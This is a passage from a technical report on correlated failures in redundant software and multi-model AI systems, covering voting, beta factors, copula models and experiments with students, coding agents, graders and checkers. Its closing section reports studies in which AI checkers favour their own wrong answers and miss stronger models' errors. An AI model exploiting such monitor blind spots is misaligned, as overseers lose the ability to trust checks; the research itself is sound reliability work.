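This is hard to achieve, because an ambiguous question or a mistake in the specification can cause trouble for every method. Littlewood and Miller found a negative covariance in data from an experiment with deliberately planted errors, but Littlewood and colleagues call that case contrived and see no way to justify the assumption for a real system. Different difficulty functions don't guarantee negatively correlated failures. In the example with a 10% overlap, the functions differ on most of the hard inputs and the covariance is still positive. *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity* (2023), which applies the theory to neural networks, therefore goes too far in concluding that different functions will make failures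 negatively correlated.

Building programs by different methods can reduce shared failures even when the failures aren't independent. Since 2θAθB is never more than θA² + θB², a mixed pair fails together no more often than the average of an all-A pair and an all-B pair. But if method B's programs are much less reliable, two programs built by method A may be safer than one of each. With majority voting among three versions, mixing methods can increase the failure rate.

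### What counts as a version of an AI model

For a language model, the development process is mostly training. Training the same design on the same data again from a different random starting point would produce another version. The method includes the training data, the architecture, the fine-tuning and any teacher model whose answers the developer used for training.

Programs written by AI fit the original theory more closely, because each program stays fixed once written. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) uses 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language in place of human programmers. The paper lists shared training data and overlapping model families among the reasons the results may not be independent.

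Two suppliers probably build their assistants with different but overlapping methods. If both models were trained on the same web pages, a false statement common on those pages can cause errors in both, which raises the covariance. A shared teacher causes a further problem, because the two models are no longer independent draws. Suppose half of all possible teachers would misread the question about two currencies, and students copy their teacher exactly. Two students would both get it wrong a quarter of the time if they had separate teachers, but half the time if they shared one. A shared teacher can therefore make the joint failure rate higher than Littlewood and Miller's formula gives.

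*A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) describes a way to look for such links. The method estimates each task's difficulty from the failure rate of the other models, calculates how often two models should both fail at that difficulty, and compares this with how often they do. It gives extra weight to joint failures on easy tasks, because difficulty can't explain them well. The method would still miss a mistake that nearly every model makes, because the high failure rate would make the task look hard.

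The analogy is also imperfect because language models sample their outputs. For a conventional program, θ(x) is an average over possible programs. For a language model, it is an average over possible models and over the runs of each one, so we can't tell from θ(x) alone how useful a second model would be. Take the 2% of inputs with a θ of one half. If half of the possible models always fail on each of these inputs and the others never do, running one model twice doesn't help, while using two separately trained models cuts the joint failure rate to 0.5%. But if every model fails on these inputs half the time by chance, running one model twice also gives 0.5%, and a second model adds nothing. Repeated runs can distinguish the two cases. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) found that models' failures concentrate on a few inputs, which is closer to the first case, where a second model helps.

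### Shared causes and imperfect voters

Because engineers rarely know the difficulty function, they often use models with fewer unknowns. The most common is Fleming's beta factor, which is the default in standards such as IEC 61508, according to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026). It divides a component's failures into those it has alone and those from a shared cause that disables the whole group. If β is the share of failures with a shared cause, and p is small, then

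chance that both fail ≈ β × p + [(1 − β) × p]²

With p at one in 1,000 and β at 5%, two components fail together about 51 times in a million, instead of once if their failures were independent. Typical values of β are 1% to 10% for well-designed redundant equipment, and higher when the components share their design, environment or maintenance. The example in which 2% of inputs each make half of all versions fail corresponds to a β of about 50%, so an engineer who used a value from hardware could be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

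To estimate β for AI models, we have to run them on the same inputs and observe enough failures to see how many coincide. Suppose the company's two assistants each fail 20 times in 20,000 test conversations, but never in the same one. By the rule of three, the joint failure rate could still be 150 in a million, for a β of about 15%.

Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, combine a beta factor with a voter that can itself fail. If the voter fails with probability v, and at least two of three models fail with probability m, then

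chance that the system fails = v + (1 − v) × m

If three models fail independently, each 1% of the time, at least two of them fail together about 0.03% of the time (m). A voter that fails once in 1,000 uses raises the total to 0.13% and causes about three quarters of the failures. Adding more models cannot bring the total below the voter's own failure rate, v. Voting on free text is harder than voting on numbers, because a program has to decide whether two differently worded answers agree. The voter also needs a rule for when a model is unavailable. This fallback caused the only failure of the vote in Tunctürk and colleagues' experiment.

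Tunctürk and colleagues' model also shows that adding weak members can make a vote less reliable. If three AI models fail independently at rates of 0.1%, 10% and 40%, a majority vote may fail about 4% of the time, because the two weak models can outvote the good one. The company would do better to use the best model alone. To apply the voting model, the company needs separate test results for each AI model, a log of the voter's own mistakes, and joint test results to estimate the beta factor. Tunctürk and colleagues did not have the last two, so they tried a range of values.

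When components tend to fail together, a backup helps less, but a chain that needs every component to work fails less often. If two steps each fail 1% of the time, the chain fails 1.99% of the time if the failures are independent, but only 1% if the steps always fail together. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) therefore treats multiplying the success rates as cautious for a chain with positively correlated failures, but unsafe for a backup.

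### A model of correlated errors

A copula is a way of linking several probabilities without changing any of them. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, use one for language models that answer true-or-false questions. On each question, model j gets a hidden score

Zⱼ = √ρ × U + √(1 − ρ) × ξⱼ

where U is shared by all the models, ξⱼ belongs to model j alone, and both follow the standard bell curve. The model answers wrongly if its score is below a threshold, which is set to match its error rate, ε. The correlation ρ determines how much of the score is shared.

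The shared part, U, acts as the difficulty of the question. If U is low enough, more than half of the models will be wrong, and adding models makes a wrong majority more certain. With equally accurate models and the same ρ for every pair, the error rate of a very large group therefore falls only to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(ε) / √ρ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is below z. If each model is wrong 1% of the time, the floor is about 0.0002% when ρ is 0.25, 0.05% when ρ is 0.5, and 0.47% when ρ is 0.8.

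This model needs each AI model's error rate and the correlation for every pair, all measured on the same questions. Even perfect measurements of pairs do not determine how a larger group behaves. In the example where 2% of inputs cause half of all versions to fail, one version fails 1% of the time and two fail together 0.5% of the time. A copula with a ρ of about 0.88 matches both figures but predicts that a vote among very many versions would fail 0.66% of the time. The vote would fail 1% of the time, however many versions voted. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* warns that a guarantee based on a fitted model of dependence can be wrong in a way that more data will not fix.

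### A simple second system that may have no faults

Multiplying two small probabilities is easier to defend in one arrangement, where a complex system, A, has a backup, B, that is simple enough to have no dangerous faults. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) consider this arrangement in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*. They had in mind the Sizewell B reactor, where the main shutdown system has about 100,000 lines of code and the backup is hard-wired.

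Let pA be the probability that A fails on a demand, and pB the probability that B has any dangerous fault. If B has none, the pair can't fail. If B has one, Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, which is that B fails whenever A does. Then

chance that both fail ≤ pA × pB

Differences in difficulty between demands do not invalidate this multiplication, because whether B has a fault does not depend on the demand. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, compare the situation to drawing one ball from an urn of demands and another from an urn of programs. Given the contents of the urns, drawing a demand on which A fails does not change the chance that the program drawn for B is faulty.

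But an assessor doesn't know the contents, and one misunderstood requirement could affect both systems. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability, C, for causes common to both. If C is one in 100,000, pA is one in 1,000 and pB is one in 100, the total is about two in 100,000, and half of it comes from C.

A 2005 incident shows why C matters. Two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer controlling fuel transfer could not send commands to the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the designers had made the aircraft's warning system ignore it unless both main fuel computers had failed.

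Evidence for a low pB can include a formal proof and a record of tests without failure, but a single dangerous fault disproves the claim. Nobody could make such a claim for a second language model, but it may be realistic for a short program with a narrow job. Suppose the phone company's assistant tries to issue a refund above its $50 limit in one conversation in 1,000, and a few lines of ordinary code are meant to block any such refund. If the company is 99% sure that this code has no dangerous fault, and the assistant and the code share no causes of failure, the chance of an excessive refund is at most one in 100,000 per conversation. The code might also block refunds it should allow.

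As with the service that risks a faulty update, the average differs from the most likely outcome. The average is at most 20 excessive refunds over two million conversations, but there is a 99% chance of none and a 1% chance of as many as 2,000.

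## Measured joint failures among AI models

Researchers have run many programs and models on the same inputs and counted how often they fail together. The first large count used programs written by students.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities write the same program without discussing it. The program reads simulated radar data, checks 15 geometric conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each student's version had to pass 200 random tests and then ran on a million more. A version failed a test if any of its 241 outputs differed from those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

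Six of the programs never failed, and the average failure rate was 7 in 10,000. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million tests, but this happened on 1,255. On two of those tests, eight programs failed at once. One program written in Virginia failed 323 times, and a program written in California failed on all 323 of the same inputs, although two programs failing independently would probably not have shared a single failure.

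The students had made the same subtle mistakes. Four compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different result once the computer rounds the numbers. Others, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, allowed for an angle of 180 degrees but forgot that it could also be zero.

Avizienis and some of his former students objected that a more disciplined development process would have removed most of these faults. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that the critics' own experiments, where they had published failure rates, had produced less reliable programs. A NASA group had also rejected the assumption that programs fail independently, using 20 programs from a more controlled process. The reply also reports that a majority vote among three of the students' programs failed on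 average on 4 inputs in 100,000, about 17 times less often than a single program. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, the vote would have failed on about one input in a million.

### The same experiment with coding agents

Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 with AI coding agents in place of students. They kept the original specification, the 200 acceptance tests and the million random inputs. They made 69 attempts using five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the acceptance tests. Two or more of these programs failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to an average of 131 across all 17,296 possible groups of three.

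Both results follow from one shared fault. The published counts fit a pattern in which 18 of the 48 programs fail on the same 419 inputs, and two others fail together on ten more. A vote among three programs goes wrong on the 419 inputs only if at least two of the three belong to the 18. This is true of 31% of the possible groups of three, so on average a vote fails on about 131 of these inputs. The difficulty function, which is the share of programs that fail on a given input, is 37.5% for each of the 419. Voting still helps because this share is below one half.

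Much of the improvement came from outvoting one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times and accounted for more than half of all the failures. Without it, the same calculation gives an average of 173 failures for a single program and 123 for a vote among three, a reduction of 29% instead of 66%. None of the accepted programs from one agent, OpenAI's Codex, failed, so voting would not have helped anyone who had known to choose Codex.

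Voting cut failures 17-fold among the students' programs in 1986 but only threefold among the agents' programs in 2026, even though joint failures were ten times as common as expected under independence in 1986 and less than four times as common in 2026. The count of joint failures treats an input on which two programs fail the same as one on which 18 fail. The students made a greater variety of mistakes, and no more than eight of their programs ever failed on the same input.

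Ron and colleagues trace many of the joint failures to parts of the specification that are hard or ambiguous, and found that difficulty mattered more than ambiguity. The main fault is a geometry mistake in two conditions that depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but when the points form a long, flat triangle, that circle is much larger than the smallest one that contains them. Two other conditions were ambiguous because the specification did not say which of two equivalent methods to use for measuring an angle, and rounding made the answers differ. Knight and Leveson had corrected their specification after an earlier experiment, and did not think the specification had caused any of the shared faults they found.

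### Programs for contest problems

Both experiments used a single specification, whereas *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, by Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, covers 224 programming-contest problems and 12 models, though not the strongest of 2026. After discarding programs that failed basic checks, they found that a single program solved its problem completely 88% of the time. A vote among three programs raised this to 90%, and a vote among five to 91%.

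| How the programs were chosen | Share of the independent gain, three programs | Share of the independent gain, five programs |
|---|---|---|
| All combinations | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| All from one model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| All in one programming language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| All from one style of prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |

Using different models therefore helped most, and varying the prompt hardly mattered. Pairs of models varied widely around the average. Combining programs from GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash achieved 0.69 of the independent gain with five versions, while voting made one pair of weak models less reliable. No combination beat the best model, GPT-OSS, which solved 98% of the problems alone.

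Contest problems have precise specifications, so ambiguity probably doesn't explain these shared failures. Nogueira and colleagues also inspected about 650 faulty programs by hand. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying fault. The programs had to decide whether values on a grid were connected, and they relied on totals such as the grid's dimensions instead of where the values were. A company that sees two programs fail on different tests therefore can't conclude that they have different faults.

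### When models choose the same wrong answer

For systems that answer questions, it also matters whether two models give the same wrong answer. The comparison program calls in a human when the phone company's two assistants disagree, even if both are wrong, but if they give the same wrong answer, the customer receives it.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models give the same wrong answer, using two public collections of multiple-choice results. When two of the 71 models on the Helm leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often on their mistakes.

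More accurate models also agreed more, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for these shared features. They interpret this as a sign that models are converging as they improve. Another possible reason is that accurate models no longer make careless mistakes, so their remaining errors are on questions with one especially tempting wrong option or an incorrect answer key. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers as equally plausible. The measure also leaves out questions that only one of the two models got wrong, so it does not show that strong models fail together more often overall. In the contest problems, the stronger models had more distinctive patterns of failure.

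Shared mistakes can make a majority vote among models less accurate. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 questions about Colombian law, with four options each. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 90.5% correctly, while a majority vote of all 15 was correct on 84.3%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

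The majority vote beat 11 of the 15 models, whose average score was 74.6%, so Manrique and colleagues go too far in concluding that majority voting does not help. If the models' errors had been independent, 15 models of this quality would have had a correct majority about 98% of the time, and the actual vote fell well short of that. Manrique and colleagues also point out, as if the group knew nearly all the answers, that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. That figure is little evidence of what the models know, because at least one of 15 people guessing at random among four options would be right on 98.7% of questions.

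### Errors that averaging cannot remove

In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) tested whether groups of models are better suited to numerical estimates, where one model's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate. They asked 15 small and medium-sized open-weight models 529 questions that call for a rough estimate of some quantity, collected 2.5 million answers, and measured errors in powers of ten.

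They split each error into a part that a model repeats whenever it answers that question and a part that varies between attempts. For the typical model, the repeated part made up 91% of the variance. Averaging removes only the varying part, so teams of 30 copies of one model reduced the error by a median of 1.7%. Independent attempts with no repeated error would have reduced it by at least 74%. By the formula for effective sample size, 30 attempts with a correlation of 0.906 are equivalent to 1.1 independent ones.

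Different models shared much of the repeated error too. All 15 tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones. Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% compared with teams of identical copies, but the mixture was not reliably better than copies of its best member. Fortuna and Bertalanič tried 4,928 mixtures, and none significantly beat copies of the most accurate model.

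The agents also saw each other's answers and revised their own over two further rounds. Disagreement within the typical team fell by 93%, but the repeated error hardly changed, so the increased agreement was not a sign of accuracy. The study did not allow the models long reasoning or test the strongest systems, so its percentages may not apply to those systems.

### Three agents reading chemical hazard pages

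Tunctürk and colleagues tested a system that is closer to a working product. One agent finds a substance's page on the European Chemicals Agency's website, another captures images of the page, and a third reads the images and lists the official hazard codes. The researchers replaced the third agent with three, based on GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the much smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and kept each code that at least two of them reported. An answer counted as correct only if its set of codes matched the agency's record exactly.

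Each agent read saved pages for nine substances, including acetone and nicotine, ten times per substance. Server errors spoiled three of the 270 calls, leaving 267. The estimated failure probabilities below are ranges based on many different prior beliefs, as in HIP-LLM. They also depend on the assumption that 80% of substances in use have more than one hazard code.

| System | Failures | Estimated failure probability |
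|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 90 | 0.05–3.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 of 87 | 8.2–12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30 of 90 | 33.9–37.7% |
| Vote, calculated from the agents' separate results | – | 3.6–6.2% |
| Vote, from the answers it actually gave | 1 of 90 | 1.2–5.0% |

The vote corrected 36 of the 37 individual failures, but it did not clearly beat GPT-5-mini, which made no mistakes. The vote failed once, on acetone. A server error had removed Gemini's answer, so the two remaining agents had to agree on each code. GPT-5-mini answered correctly, but Qwen left out one code, so the vote failed.

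The calculated range for the vote's failure rate assumes that the program combining the answers fails once in 1,000 uses. If that program failed 5% of the time, the vote would fail in 8.3% to 10.8% of cases, about as often as Gemini alone. At 10%, the vote would fail more often than Gemini alone. Assumptions about shared causes had much less effect. Even if every failure of the best agent came from a cause common to all three, the top of the range would rise only from 6.2% to 7.2%, because the best agent rarely failed. This beta-factor calculation leaves out causes that affect only the two weaker agents, which can outvote the best one.

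The effective sample is also much smaller than 267 calls. Gemini's seven failures were all on one substance, and Qwen's 30 were on three others. The effective sample size would be nine if each substance always gave the same result and 267 if all the calls were independent, and Tunctürk and colleagues can say only that it is somewhere in between. For GPT-5-mini, 90 independent successes would give a 95% upper bound of 3.3% on the failure rate, but nine would give 28%. When the researchers repeated the analysis with one result per substance, the ranges for the vote and the best agent overlapped almost completely.

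The small sample also limits what we can learn about joint failures. If Gemini and Qwen failed independently, we would expect both to fail in about three runs, but this never happened. Only one substance was difficult for Gemini and three were for Qwen, and there was a four in seven chance that these would not overlap by luck, so the lack of joint failures is hardly evidence that the two models have different weaknesses.

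### When adding a model helps

In all five experiments that reported failure rates, a vote beat the average member but not the best one.

| Experiment | Average member fails | Best member fails | Vote fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson, three student programs | 0.07% | 0% | 0.004% |
| Ron and colleagues, three agent-written programs | 0.039% | 0% | 0.013% |
| Nogueira and colleagues, five contest programs | 12% | 2% | 9% |
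| Manrique and colleagues, 15 models on law | 25.4% | 9.5% | 15.7% |
| Tunctürk and colleagues, three agents on hazard pages | 14% | 0% | 1.1% |

The comparison with the best member is somewhat unfair to voting, because the researchers used the same tests to pick that member. All 27 student programs had passed their acceptance tests, and nobody could have told beforehand which six would never fail. A 200-case test has a 92% chance of missing a fault that affects 419 inputs in a million, like the agents' mistake about circles. Voting is most useful when the candidates are similar in quality and their owner can't tell which is best. In the estimation study, the error of a five-model team depended almost entirely on its members' average accuracy, and hardly at all on how correlated their errors were.

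Models' different strengths don't help if they all receive the same bad input. Two of the hardest questions about Colombian law concerned a resolution whose text the models did not have, and at most one of the 15 models answered each correctly. Tunctürk and colleagues gave all three agents the same saved page, so if the earlier agents had saved the page for the wrong substance, all three would probably have reported the wrong hazards. A second assistant at the phone company offers little protection against wrong prices if it reads the same out-of-date price list.

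The rule for combining answers can matter as much as the choice of models. Suppose the company's better assistant is wrong in 1% of conversations and the other in 3%, and both give the same wrong answer in 0.4%. If a human settles every disagreement correctly, customers receive 8,000 wrong answers a year instead of the 20,000 they would get from the better assistant alone, but the human has to settle up to 64,000 conversations. If a program instead chose between the assistants at random whenever they disagreed, customers would receive more wrong answers than from the better assistant alone.

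### One model checking another

Many companies use a second model to check the first one's answers rather than to produce its own. The checker can share the first model's mistakes, just as a second version can. Kim and colleagues showed this by using one model's answers as the key for grading others. Models less accurate than the grader scored too high, because the grader accepted wrong answers that it would have given itself, while more accurate models scored too low. A company that grades a better new assistant with an older model may therefore record correct answers as failures.

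Models used together as graders also tend to get the same items wrong. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine models were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors were independent, they would be expected to all be wrong on less than one item. Their nine votes carried about as much information as 2.2 independent votes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), the votes of ten graders carried about as much information as 3.5 independent votes.

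A panel with a low effective number of independent votes can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026) describes a panel of 21 combinations of models and prompts for labelling products that was equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes but still outperformed every individual grader. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 between graders from the same model family and 0.34 between graders from different families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that model family did not generally explain the shared errors, so a company has to measure them for the models it plans to use.

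An AI model that checks answers may be especially lenient with its own. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, the checkers were not told which model had written each answer. Every checker was more likely to accept its own wrong answers than those of other models, even after allowing for how strict each checker was and how convincing each model's errors were. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that a checker also accepted more wrong answers from another model when that model's solutions more closely resembled the checker's own.

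Improving the first model can also make the checker's job harder. In *Variation in Verification* (2025), 15 models wrote solutions and 15 checked them. Weaker models often contradicted themselves, which made their errors easier to detect. Stronger models did so less often, and checkers missed a larger share of their errors. An upgrade that halves the assistant's failures could therefore reduce the number that reach customers by less than half.

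Repeated checks have the same limit as repeated attempts at a task. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) shows this with a model in which each error has its own probability of passing a check. Suppose a checker accepts 20% of wrong answers. If every wrong answer has the same 20% chance of passing each check, only 0.8% pass three checks. But if 10% of wrong answers always pass and the others each have an 11% chance, about 10% pass all three, and further checks barely lower that figure.

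Some evidence suggests that different checkers have different weaknesses. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that leading models' errors depended more on the model than on how hard the requirement was to judge. On coding tasks, GPT-5.4 tended to treat optional conditions as required, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes overlooked missing steps. On research tasks, GPT-5.4 was more permissive than it was on coding tasks, and Claude Opus 4.7 was strict about facts and formatting. A company could use these differences by sending an answer to a human if either of two checkers rejects it, but the human would then also have to review more good answers.

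The company should test its checker on mistakes its assistant has actually made. Suppose the checker catches 90% of errors that staff invented for the test, but only 60% of the assistant's real errors. If the assistant is wrong in 1% of two million conversations a year, the company would expect 2,000 wrong answers to get past the checker, but the true number would be 8,000. People also need to find some of the real errors without using the checker, because a collection made only from errors it flagged would leave out the ones it misses.
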